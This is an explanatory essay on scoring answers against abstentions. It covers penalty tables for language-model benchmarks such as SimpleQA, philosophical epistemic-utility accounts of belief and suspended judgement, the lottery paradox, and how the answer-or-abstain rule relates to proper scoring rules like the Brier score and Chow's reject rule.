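# Scoring answers and abstentions by later correctness when the scorer does not know the truth

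## What is being scored, and what does the scorer know?

A person who receives a question can answer it or decline to, perhaps by saying "I don't know". Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have the same two options. Examiners, organisers of forecasting contests and researchers who test language models all have to decide how many points each option earns. Some exams deduct points for errors, but most of the popular tests of language models give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Philosophers ask the related question of when someone should believe a claim and when they should leave the matter open.

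The respondent is the person or model that answers or abstains (declines to answer). The scorer is whoever sets and applies the scoring rule.

### The score table

The simplest rule that treats errors and abstentions differently has one adjustable number, the penalty L, which is zero or more.

| What the respondent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 1 |
| Abstains | 0 |
| Answers wrongly | −L |

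Suppose respondents A and B face the same ten questions. A answers all ten and gets six right. B leaves five blank and gets four of the other five right.

| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A's score is 6 − 4L and B's is 4 − L, so they tie at L = 2/3. A scores higher when L is below that value, and B scores higher when it is above. A has two more right answers than B and three more wrong ones. Whether that makes A better depends on how much harm an error does, which can't be determined from the answer sheets.

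Real respondents differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A scorer who counts only right answers ranks o4-mini first, but the order flips once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 of a point. At L = 1, the scores per hundred questions are −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA and reports somewhat different figures (20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, against 16.0% and 20.8%). With those figures, the two models tie at a penalty of about 0.08, which is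 still small.

With more respondents, the order can keep changing as L grows. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models at penalties of 1 and 2. OpenAI's o1-preview, with 42.7% right and 48.1% wrong, comes first at L = 1 and fifth at L = 2. Claude-3-sonnet, which abstained on 75% of the questions and got only 5.7% right, climbs from a near-tie for third place to first. Ravikumar also adds an imaginary respondent that always abstains, which scores 0 and beats all eight models at both penalties.

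The same rule is easier to understand in different units. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error, where t = L/(1 + L) and L is the penalty for an error. A penalty of 3 then becomes a reward of 0.75 for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − t, 0 and −t for the same three outcomes. Switching between versions only shifts and stretches the scale, so it never changes the ranking of respondents. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the respondent's probability of being correct, p, is above the threshold t.

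At t = 0.75 a respondent who leaves all ten questions blank collects 7.5 points. B gets 4 + 5 × 0.75 = 7.75 and A gets 6. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives the general formula. Coverage is the share of questions that the respondent answers, 100% for A and 50% for B. Per question, the gain over constant abstention is

coverage × (accuracy on the answered questions − t).

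For B that is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.75) = 0.025, and for A it is 1 × (0.60 − 0.75) = −0.15. Answering scores better overall than abstaining only if the share of given answers that are right exceeds t. When o1-preview answered, it was right 47% of the time, the best rate among Ravikumar's eight models but below the 50% needed to break even when the penalty is 1. Every model's answers therefore scored below zero on average, so a respondent that always abstains comes first without showing any knowledge.

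The value of L has to be chosen, because it can't be read from the table. Kalai and colleagues tie it to the harm an error does, and remark that a made-up expansion of an acronym is less harmful than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Ravikumar calls the setting a design decision and would rather publish scores across a range of penalties than defend one.

### Answers, beliefs and degrees of confidence

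In this table, an answer is an assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion (2021) describes as the act of claiming that something is the case. A respondent who writes "Canberra" has made an assertion without attaching a probability to it. "Canberra, 70%" is a different kind of report and needs a different kind of scoring rule.

An assertion may reflect an outright belief, which means taking a claim to be true, as opposed to holding it to some degree. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, also work with suspended judgement, a third option besides saying yes or no to a claim. *Suspended Judgment* (Friedman, 2011) opens with a common caricature of their field that leaves this option out. Friedman elsewhere calls it the "I don't know" or "I can't say" option. Suspending judgement takes more than lacking an opinion. Someone who has never heard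 of the Treaty of Tordesillas neither believes nor disbelieves that Spain signed it in 1494, but they haven't suspended judgement about it, because they have never considered the matter.

The score depends only on what a respondent writes, which can differ from what the respondent believes. B may believe that the answer to question 7 is 1912 but leave it blank because L is 9 and B is only 85% sure. A may have no view about question 7 but write 1912 because L is 0 and a wrong guess loses no points. Scoring the belief or the suspension of judgment itself requires adding something to the table.

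The "85% sure" in that example is a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The p that the respondent compares with the threshold is their credence that their own answer is correct. One test of credences is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency of being right. In an illustration that Kalai and colleagues borrow from the statistician A. P. Dawid, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on for every other probability.

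Calibration doesn't make a model accurate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong and it gives each one 0% confidence. But calibration does provide a p worth comparing with t, which the table can't. The table gives the respondent a reason to abstain below the threshold, but, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, a model with that incentive may still lack an accurate estimate of its own chance of being right.

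### Declining for other reasons

Ignorance is only one reason for declining a question. A doctor won't tell a stranger a patient's diagnosis, and a chatbot may refuse to give the recipe for a nerve agent even if it has learned it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, groups the reasons for declining into three kinds: something about the question makes it unanswerable, the model lacks confidence in its answer, or answering would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy.

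The score table suits unanswerable questions and missing knowledge, but not safety refusals. It would give a full point for a correct nerve gas recipe and treat a refusal to provide one as missing knowledge. Ravikumar leaves safety refusals to separate tests for this reason. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions for language models, also excludes refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. In what follows, abstention means declining to answer because the respondent doesn't know, or doesn't know well enough.

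Even so, deciding whether a reply is an answer or an abstention takes some judgement. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it refrains from directly answering, including replies that express uncertainty or answer only part of the question. Wen and colleagues mention replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...", which give an answer while disclaiming it. The table has no row for such replies. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are deliberately simple. A scorer who wants clean data can prescribe the wording of an abstention. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, only the exact reply "IDK" counts as abstaining, and an empty reply counts as an error.

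### Judging the choice and judging the result

A meteorologist studies the pressure charts, puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 90%, and says that it will rain. It stays dry. At L = 1, the answer's expected score was 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the meteorologist scores −1.

In an example from OpenAI's post, someone who has no idea when a stranger was born guesses "September 10". The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so its expected score at L = 1 is about −0.99. If it happens to be right, the guesser still receives 1.

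A choice can be judged ex ante, by what was known at the time, or ex post, by how it turned out. Ex ante, the meteorologist did well to answer and the guesser should have abstained, but the ex post scores put the guesser two points ahead. Similarly, losing a good bet does not mean the gambler chose badly.

Both judgements use the same table. Before the outcome is known, the respondent multiplies 1 by p and −L by 1 − p, and compares the sum with 0. Afterwards, the probabilities no longer matter, and an answer scores either 1 or −L. Grading by later correctness is therefore ex post, while "should the model have answered?" is most naturally a question about the choice ex ante. Much of the difficulty in the subject comes from trying to derive one judgement from the other.

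An ex ante verdict also depends on whose probability is used. A respondent who is 95% sure of something because of a rumour, and answers at L = 3, chooses well by their own credence but badly by the evidence, since the rumour might support a credence of 0.3 at best. A respondent can therefore follow the rule faithfully and still deserve criticism for the p they used.

### Four positions of the scorer

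To compute an ex post score, the scorer needs to know whether each answer is correct (y = 1) or incorrect (y = 0). Scorers differ a good deal in what they know about y.

A teacher who marks a quiz on capital cities already knows the answers, so she can mark it immediately, and only marking errors are open to dispute. Tests such as SimpleQA are meant to put their scorers in the same position by using only short questions with a single right answer.

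A forecasting contest asks in March whether the governing party will win the election in November. The scorer learns y later, so every answer goes unscored for eight months, until the organisers announce the outcome. Forecasters call this official decision the question's resolution.

Scorers often have a key or a grader that is usually right. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers have used for years to compare language models. The audit found errors in 6.49% of the questions on average, and in 57% of those on virology. Even with a perfect key, the grader can misread a reply. Kirichenko and colleagues used a language model to decide which replies were abstentions, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Moon's main grader, also a language model, agreed with human-checked labels on 97.1% of 240 replies, against 83.8% for a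 program that matched strings of text. A scorer with a faulty key usually feels as sure of it as the teacher with the capital cities, and nothing on the score sheet shows that the key is wrong.

Sometimes the scorer never learns the truth. A medieval farmer who appears in no register was born on a particular day, so a guess at that date is correct or incorrect, but the scorer cannot find out y. *AbstentionBench* includes a category of questions without a documented, commonly agreed answer. It labels abstention as the appropriate response to these questions in advance and measures how often a model abstains, so the scorer doesn't need y. This works as long as nobody could know the answer. If a respondent did know it, the method would count their correct answer as a failure to abstain.

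In all four positions the scorer can fix the rule in advance, because writing down 1, 0 and −3 doesn't require knowing y. Kalai and colleagues call a question an open rubric when the respondent can see how the scorer will treat errors and abstentions. They contrast this with the older practice of applying penalties during marking, where the model never sees them. A respondent who knows L can compare p with t whether the teacher already has the answer key or the election is eight months away. Whether language models do so when told L is an empirical question. Fixing the rule early also stops the scorer from choosing the winner. A scorer who set L after reading the answer sheets of A and B could make A win by setting it to 0.5, or B win by setting it to 1.

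The scorer can't always compute the total score. An abstention scores 0 as soon as the respondent makes it, in any of the four positions, because its score doesn't depend on y. An answer can be scored only once the scorer knows y. If the ten questions had been forecasts, the scorer could have scored B's five abstentions in March, while all ten of A's answers would still have been unscored. An answer to a question whose truth nobody ever learned would never be scored.

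## How can belief and suspended judgement be given a score?

Philosophers use a score table similar to the one for exam answers, but apply it to what a person believes, whether or not they write it down. A true belief scores R points (for "right"), a false belief loses W points (for "wrong"), and suspending judgement scores 0. R and W are both positive. A person's total is the sum over all their beliefs, so someone with two true beliefs and one false one scores 2R − W.

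Philosophers call these points epistemic utility. They measure how good a belief is as a representation of the world, leaving out its practical effects. A patient who believes she will recover may sleep better for it, but the better sleep earns no points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) surveys arguments that use these hypothetical scores to work out what a person ought to believe. R and W are supposed to reflect how much the believer cares about having true beliefs and about avoiding false ones.

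### From James to a threshold

The two numbers go back to the American philosopher William James. In his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", he responded to W. K. Clifford's claim that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James argued that someone seeking knowledge has two aims, gaining truth and avoiding error. The aims conflict. Dorst points out in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* that a person could gain every truth by believing everything, or avoid every error by believing nothing. James thought that temperament determines how a person balances the two aims. He also denied that suspending judgement is the safe choice, because someone who leaves a question open risks missing the truth about it.

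In 1962 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel assigned numbers to the two aims, setting both R and W to 1. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, and Dorst let the numbers vary. They use the same arithmetic but disagree about what the numbers describe. Easwaran takes beliefs to be basic and treats credences as a mathematical summary of them, while Dorst holds that believing something just is having enough credence in it.

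Suppose a person's credence in a claim is p. If they believe the claim, they earn R with probability p and lose W with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

pR − (1 − p)W.

Suspending judgement earns 0 whatever happens. Believing is therefore better when

pR − (1 − p)W > 0,

which rearranges to p(R + W) > W, and so to

p > W/(R + W).

With R = 1 and W = L, this is the exam threshold, L/(1 + L). With Hempel's values, the threshold is 1/2. Someone who minds an error nine times as much as they value a truth should believe only what they are more than 90% sure of.

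The Lockean thesis, named after a suggestion in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, is the view that a person should believe a claim if their credence in it is above some threshold, and should not believe it if their credence is below. At the threshold, they may either believe the claim or not. Disbelieving a claim counts as believing its negation. With R = 1 and W = 2, a person should therefore believe that it will rain if their credence in rain is above 2/3, believe that it won't if their credence is below 1/3, and suspend judgement in between.

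W is normally larger than R. Dorst uses a fair coin to explain why. Someone who valued truths more than they minded errors would do best to believe both that the coin will land heads and that it won't, since one of the two beliefs must be true and they would be guaranteed a positive score of R − W. Easwaran argues that an attitude with those scores would be only the absence of disbelief, not belief.

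### The same evidence, different beliefs

Suppose Ana and Ben read the same weather reports and both end up with a credence of 0.65 that it will rain. They differ only in their values for R and W.

| | R | W | Threshold | Expected score of believing | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05 | Suspend judgement |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.30 − 1.05 = 0.25 | Believe |

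Epistemologists disagree about whether a body of evidence ever permits more than one rational response, and those who think it does are called permissivists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Thomas Kelly, in 2014, used cases like Ana and Ben's to argue that someone could reject permissivism about credences, holding that the weather reports support exactly one credence, 0.65, and still have to accept it about beliefs, as long as Ana's and Ben's values are both reasonable. To avoid that, they would need to show that only one ratio of R to W is reasonable, which would be hard. Easwaran imagines one person who minds being wrong five times as much as they value being right and another who minds it one and a half times as much. He thinks there must be more to say about such differences than James's appeal to temperament, though he doesn't claim to have said it.

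Ben gains 2 points if it rains and loses 3 if it stays dry, while Ana gets 0 either way. A scorer who wants to rank the two has to set her own R and W, and her ranking won't show whether either of them chose well by their own values.

Dorst also lets the values change with the question under discussion. Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people hold one each. If someone asks who will win, it is natural to answer "I think Steve will", although he will probably lose. On Dorst's account, the question lowers the penalty for naming the wrong winner. If that penalty falls from 2 to 0.923, with R still at 1, the threshold drops just below 0.48, and Steve's chance of winning exceeds it. If a single rival, Peterson, holds the other 520 tickets, the natural answer is Peterson, and the threshold only has to fall below 0.52.

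With thresholds this flexible, some choice of W will fit almost any set of beliefs. Dorst replies that the purpose of a conversation limits what W can be, and that no permitted values let a person believe both a claim and its negation. These constraints are real but loose. An observer who sees someone believe a claim at a credence of 0.5 can't tell whether the believer was careless or had a low W, unless the values were recorded beforehand.

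Attitudes to risk can also enter through the decision rule. The blog post *Jamesian epistemology formalised* considers a rule that ignores credences and takes a weighted average of the best and worst scores an option could get, with weight λ on the best. For a single claim, believing gets λR − (1 − λ)W, which is positive when λ exceeds W/(R + W). The threshold is the same as before, but a person now compares it with their optimism, λ, instead of their evidence. If W is three times R and exactly one of nine rival hypotheses is true, anyone with λ above 3/4 has to pick one hypothesis and believe it, and the rule doesn't favour any of the nine. This suits James, who wanted to defend believing beyond the evidence, but it would be a strange rule for someone who has evidence and could use it.

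### The lottery

A fair lottery has 100 tickets, and exactly one will win. A person with R = 1 and W = 9 has a threshold of 0.9. Their credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.99, so they should believe of each ticket that it will lose. They also believe, correctly, that one ticket will win, so their 101 beliefs can't all be true.

Combining the beliefs also causes a problem. The person should believe that tickets 1 to 9 will all lose, because the probability of that is 0.91. But the probability that tickets 1 to 11 will all lose is 0.89, so they should suspend judgement on that, even though they believe of each of the eleven tickets that it will lose.

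This odd set of beliefs scores higher on average than suspending judgement on one ticket or on all of them. Whichever ticket wins, 99 of the beliefs about losing tickets are true and one is false, so the set earns 99 − 9 = 90 points. Suspending judgement on all 100 tickets earns 0. Giving up the belief about ticket 1 would make the rest consistent, but the remaining beliefs earn 99 points if ticket 1 wins and 89 if it doesn't, an average of 89.1.

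Raising W solves the problem only for lotteries up to a certain size. In the 100-ticket lottery, believing that every ticket will lose becomes a sure loss once W exceeds 99, which puts the threshold above 0.99. But in a 1,000-ticket lottery, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, and the problem returns. For n tickets, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the condition as W < (n − 1)R, which a large enough lottery satisfies for any W.

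One solution is to require beliefs to be consistent and to include everything that follows from them. According to Dorst, Hempel imposed such a requirement, and only this kept him from the Lockean thesis. But the requirement doesn't follow from wanting truth and avoiding error, and in the lottery it lowers the expected score.

Easwaran accepts the inconsistency. His example is Dr. Truthlove, who loves having true beliefs and hates having false ones. She has written a carefully researched book and believes every claim in it. Every earlier book on the subject has turned out to contain mistakes, so she also believes that hers contains at least one. She therefore knows that at least one of her beliefs is false. She would be doing something wrong if another set of beliefs dominated hers, meaning that it would score higher however the world turned out. Easwaran proves that nothing dominates a set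 of beliefs that matches some assignment of probabilities and the threshold W/(R + W). Dr. Truthlove's beliefs can meet this condition, so she can keep believing every claim in the book and also that the book contains a mistake.

The only logical requirement that has to be dropped is that all of a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. A person who believes a claim should still believe whatever follows from that claim alone. When W is larger than R, believing both a claim and its negation earns R − W, which is less than the 0 for suspending judgement on both. With W = 9 and R = 1, believing nine or fewer claims that can't all be true always earns a total below 0.

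Dorst also offers an explanation of why the inconsistency looks so bad. People readily say "I think her ticket will lose" based only on statistics. Beliefs in this everyday sense are best guesses, and it is sensible to make 100 good guesses while expecting one to be wrong. Philosophers have also wanted people to be able to use their beliefs as premises in reasoning, and premises do need to be consistent. In Dorst's view, those premises should be things a person is certain of, and nobody should be certain that ticket 1 will lose.

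This seems right about the lottery, but Dorst also holds that flatly asserting something in the course of an inquiry requires certainty. If so, a person may believe that a ticket will lose and yet not be entitled to say so. An exam with a threshold of 0.9 rewards good enough guesses, so a right answer on it needn't be something that the respondent was in a position to assert.

### Doing without credences

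The derivation of the threshold assumes that people have precise credences, which some philosophers doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Daniel Rothschild (2021) that uses only beliefs and dominance. Rothschild allows some claims to matter more than others. A belief about the fundamental theory of physics might earn 10 points if true and lose 20 if false, while a belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park might earn 1 or lose 2. The penalty W is twice the reward R in both cases, so the threshold is 2/3 for both.

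Rothschild proved that a set of beliefs fits some assignment of probabilities and a given threshold if and only if no other set dominates it under any distribution of importance that keeps the ratio of W to R constant. Easwaran had found that checking for dominance under a single fixed R and W is not enough, because with four or more possible situations, some undominated sets of beliefs fit no assignment of probabilities.

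The theorem covers every way of distributing importance among beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to using it as a rule for that reason, since it is unclear why a person should care about being dominated according to values that aren't theirs. Someone might believe both that it will rain and that it won't, and care ten times as much about the belief in rain (R = 10, W = 20) as about the belief in dry weather (R = 1, W = 2). They score 10 − 2 = 8 if it rains and 1 − 20 = −19 if it stays dry. Suspending judgement on both would score worse in the rain, so it doesn't dominate holding both beliefs, and neither does keeping just one of them. If the two beliefs mattered equally, which this person doesn't think they do, with R = 1 and W = 2 for each, the pair would score −1 in any weather and suspending judgement on both would dominate it.

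A defender of Rothschild's rule could say that people are often unsure how much each claim matters and should want beliefs that hold up under any weighting. That is fair advice for people who are unsure. Dorst's theory instead rules out the values in this case, because it requires the reward for correctly believing a claim to be smaller than the penalty for wrongly believing its negation. Here the reward is 10 and the penalty is only 2.

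### Is suspending judgement worth nothing?

So far suspension has earned 0. Suppose that it earns s instead. Believing is then better when pR − (1 − p)W > s, that is, when

p > (W + s)/(R + W).

With R = 1 and W = 2, a reward of 0.1 for suspending judgement raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.70, and a penalty of 0.1 lowers it to 0.63. Ana was suspending judgement at 0.65, so the penalty would lead her to believe that it will rain.

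A small reward for suspending judgement can be absorbed into the other two numbers. Subtracting 0.1 from every score removes the reward and leaves R = 0.9 and W = 2.1. As with the exam scores, this shift doesn't change the ranking, and Dorst, citing Easwaran, calls the zero inessential. The ranking depends only on how far a true belief scores above suspension and how far a false one scores below it.

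This holds only while the list of claims stays the same. The list is fixed in an exam because the scorer sets the questions, so the scorer can safely give 0.75 of a point for every "I don't know". But a person thinking for themselves can add claims to the list. If suspending judgement earned 0.1 of a point and having no opinion earned 0, anyone could raise their score by wondering how many hairs each passing dog has and leaving the question open. If suspending judgement lost them 0.1 of a point, people would score better by never considering a question they might not settle.

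Philosophers disagree about whether suspending judgement differs from having no opinion at all. In the simplest version of the theory, a person counts as suspending judgement on every claim in a given list that they don't believe. Someone who has never heard of the Treaty of Tordesillas therefore scores 0, as does a historian who has compared conflicting documents about it and left the question open. Friedman counts only the historian as suspending judgement.

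Dorst replies that suspending judgement on a claim and having no opinion about it must get the same score, even if they are different attitudes. Neither score depends on whether the claim is true, so if one were higher, the attitude with that score would always be better and nobody could rationally have the other. Easwaran records the difference without scoring it, by leaving claims that a person has never considered off that person's list.

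The reply works if accuracy is all that counts, but suspension may also have standards of another kind. The historian may have left the question open because the documents conflict, or because she got bored halfway through the archive. She gets 0 either way, but only in the first case did she suspend judgement for a good reason. To tell the cases apart, someone has to look at the evidence she had and what she did with it, because finding out later what happened in 1494 wouldn't show why she left the question open.

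### Adding the accuracy of credences

A person's credences can be more or less accurate too. One common measure squares the difference between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Pettigrew (2015), in *Accuracy and the Credence-Belief Connection*, shows that adding the result to the score for beliefs, though it seems natural, can undo one of the main arguments for having coherent credences, meaning credences that obey the laws of probability.

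The argument is that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible case. Pettigrew's example is Cleo, who has a credence of 0.7 in a claim X and 0.6 in its negation. These are incoherent because they add up to 1.3 rather than 1. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 are closer to the truth whether X is true or not.

Cleo and the rival now have beliefs as well. The threshold for belief is 0.7, and inaccuracy is 0 for a true belief, 1 for a false one and 0.3 for suspending judgement. Cleo is exactly at the threshold for X, so she may believe it, and she does. She suspends judgement on the negation of X, and the rival suspends judgement on both.

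| Inaccuracy (lower is better) | If X is true | If X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo, credences only | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Rival, credences only | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| Cleo, credences and beliefs | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| Rival, credences and beliefs | 1.005 | 1.205 |

If X is true, Cleo's correct belief more than makes up for her less accurate credences. Pettigrew proves that no other credences, together with the beliefs that fit them at this threshold, would make her more accurate overall both if X is true and if X is false. So she can no longer be called irrational on the ground that some alternative is sure to be more accurate.

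Her credences taken by themselves do worse in both cases, but Pettigrew argues that this doesn't make her irrational. He compares her situation to a choice between gifts. The safe option brings £5 from Phil and £10 from Rachel, while the gamble brings £10 from Phil and either £20 or £2 from Rachel. Phil is certain to give more under the gamble, but it isn't irrational to prefer a sure £15 to a gamble that may bring only £12 in total.

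Pettigrew recommends that defenders of the original argument treat a belief as just a high credence. Its accuracy then adds nothing to the total, and Cleo loses her defence. Dorst prefers to settle the credences first. If Cleo moves to 0.55 and 0.45 but keeps her belief in X for now, her total improves in both cases, to 0.705 and 1.905. Judged by her new credences, she should then drop the belief. Each step is reasonable alone, but together they lead to the rival's position, which is worse than Cleo's original one if X is true. Pettigrew had already questioned the last step. Only Cleo's credences support it, and at that point she also has a belief that counts against it. Dorst's answer will satisfy those who think that credences should determine beliefs, but it gives others little reason to agree.

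People with coherent credences don't have this problem. As long as the threshold for belief fits the scores for beliefs, they expect their own combination of credences and beliefs to score best, so adding the credence and belief scores together gives them no reason to change either.

### When the credence is a range

A person may be able to say only that rain is between 60% and 70% likely. Philosophers call such a credence imprecise and often represent it by a set of precise ones. With R = 1 and W = 2, the expected score of believing in rain is −0.2 at a credence of 0.6 and 0.1 at 0.7. The threshold of 2/3 lies inside the range, so believing has the higher expected score at some credences in the set, and suspending judgement has the higher expected score at others.

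Dorst suggests that a person with imprecise credences has whatever suitable features all the precise credences in the set share. This determines whether to believe or suspend when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. When the range straddles the threshold, the person needs another rule. They could judge each option by its lowest expected score, which favours suspending, since 0 is more than −0.2, or by its highest, which favours believing. A drawback of using the lowest score is that it counts caution twice, since W already expresses how much the person minds being wrong.

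Easwaran takes beliefs as given and derives probabilities from them, so imprecise probabilities are not a problem for him. If someone with these values believes that it will rain, then 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 may all represent that belief equally well, and only their other beliefs can narrow the range. But they then have no p to consult when deciding what to believe. Dominance can show that a finished set of beliefs is defective, but many implausible sets pass this test. A person could pick one far-fetched story that they can't quite rule out and believe everything that would be true if the story were. No other set of beliefs would dominate theirs, because they would have a perfect score if the story were true.

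## How does answer-or-abstain scoring relate to proper scoring rules?

Many forecasters report a probability instead of choosing whether to answer or abstain. A meteorologist might say there is a 70% chance of rain. Whether or not it rains, the outcome doesn't show that 70% was the right number, so the scorer needs a rule that turns the probability and the outcome into points. Proper scoring rules are a large family of such rules. The answer-or-abstain table is one of them, and adding up copies of it at different thresholds produces the others.

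### Rules that make honesty pay

A respondent reports a probability q for a claim, which may be a forecast or their own answer. Their real probability is still p, and y is still 1 or 0. A scoring rule is proper if reporting q = p gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well.

The two best-known strictly proper rules are losses, so lower is better. The Brier score is (y − q)². The logarithmic score is −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. The table shows the expected loss for a respondent with p = 0.7 under four different reports. The last column uses the absolute difference between q and y.

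| Report q | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The honest report has the lowest loss in the Brier and logarithmic columns. The expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so a misreport adds the square of its size. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily, because a report of 1 that turns out to be wrong has an infinite loss.

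Plain distance isn't proper. If a respondent is 70% sure, their expected loss keeps falling as q rises to 1, so they do best by claiming to be certain. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. Someone about to draw a ball at random should have a credence of 1/3 in each colour. Whichever ball they draw, these credences are off by 2/3 for that colour and by 1/3 for each of the others, a total of 4/3. Credences of 0 in all three colours are off by a total of only 1, even though one of the colours must be drawn. With squared distances, the sensible credences do better, with a total of 2/3 against 1 for the zeros.

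### Three tables, one rule

Since L = t/(1 − t), multiplying every entry in the first version of the score table by 1 − t gives the second version, and adding t to every entry in the second gives the third.

| Correct, abstain, wrong | At t = 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, −L | 1, 0, −3 |
| 1 − t, 0, −t | 0.25, 0, −0.75 |
| 1, t, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |

Engineers have used this rule since the 1950s. Chow (1957) sought the best way for a machine to recognise characters in a noisy signal, and assigned weights to errors, rejections (the machine's abstentions) and correct recognitions. Chow returned to the subject in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), and engineers now call the resulting policy Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it for a loss of 0 for a correct classification, 1 for a wrong one and c for a rejection. The machine should reject when its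 probability for the most likely class is 1 − c or less. Subtracting these losses from 1 gives scores of 1 for a correct classification, 1 − c for a rejection and 0 for a wrong classification, which is the last version in the table with t = 1 − c. If c varies from one input to the next, as it can, the threshold varies with it.

The choice of version never changes the ranking at a single threshold, but it can when a scorer adds up results from several thresholds, because the factor 1 − t differs between them. Suppose respondents A (six right, four wrong) and B (four right, one wrong, five blank) give the same answers at t = 0.25 and at t = 0.5, where the penalties are 1/3 and 1. In the version with penalties, A gets 4.67 + 2 and B gets 3.67 + 3, so they tie at 6.67. In the version that gives t points for abstaining, A comes out ahead, with 6 + 6 = 12 to B's 5.25 + 6.5 = 11.75. A scorer who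 averages over a range of penalties is therefore also choosing how much each threshold counts, perhaps without noticing.

### What one threshold reveals

To compare the table with the Brier score, suppose the respondent reports q and the scorer submits the respondent's answer only if q is above t. In the version of the table where a correct answer earns 1 − t, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t, a submitted answer earns y − t, so its expected score is p − t.

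With t = 0.75 and p = 0.8, an honest report earns 0.05 on average, and no report earns more. But reports of 0.76 and 0.99 also earn 0.05, because the scorer submits the same answer in each case. All reports on the same side of t as p tie for the best score. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, which Levinstein calls "merely proper".

A scorer who sees the answer or the blank learns only whether p exceeds t, and the respondent needs to know only that to choose between them. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so a classifier that knows its probability is above 0.8 can answer without knowing whether it is above 0.88 or 0.96. The paper uses this fact to design a method that decides when to reject without estimating the probabilities. Similarly, a language model could do very well on an exam with a fixed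 penalty and still be unable to say how confident it is.

An observer learns much more from someone's responses at many thresholds than at one. Chow's 1970 paper shows how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. Suppose a respondent faces 100 questions, with p = 0.95 on 40 of them, 0.8 on 30 and 0.6 on the other 30. At t = 0.96 they leave everything blank. As t falls past 0.95, they answer 40 questions, and about 2 of those answers should be wrong. The 30 answers added at 0.8 should include about 6 errors, and the 30 added at 0.6 about 12. The observer can therefore predict about 20 errors in total by counting the blanks at each threshold, without marking any answers.

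If the respondent's probabilities are inaccurate, the prediction fails and Chow's rule may not be the best policy. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the estimated probabilities worsen the rule's trade-off between mistakes and rejections, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Suppose a program labelling aerial images is right 80% of the time when it is "90% sure" of a wheat field, and 95% of the time when it is "90% sure" of a lake. A single threshold on its stated confidence will be too lenient on wheat fields or too strict on lakes.

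### Adding up the thresholds

Suppose the scorer applies the rule at ten thresholds, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and averages the results. If a respondent reports a confidence of 0.7, the scorer submits their answer at the seven thresholds below 0.7 and leaves the question blank at the other three. A right answer earns 0.95 + 0.85 + ... + 0.35 = 4.55, an average of 0.455. A wrong answer loses 0.05 + 0.15 + ... + 0.65 = 2.45, an average of 0.245.

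Subtracting the Brier score from the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and halving the result gives the same numbers. With a forecast of 0.7, a correct answer scores half of 1 − (1 − 0.7)², which is 0.455, and a wrong answer scores half of 0 − (0 − 0.7)², which is −0.245.

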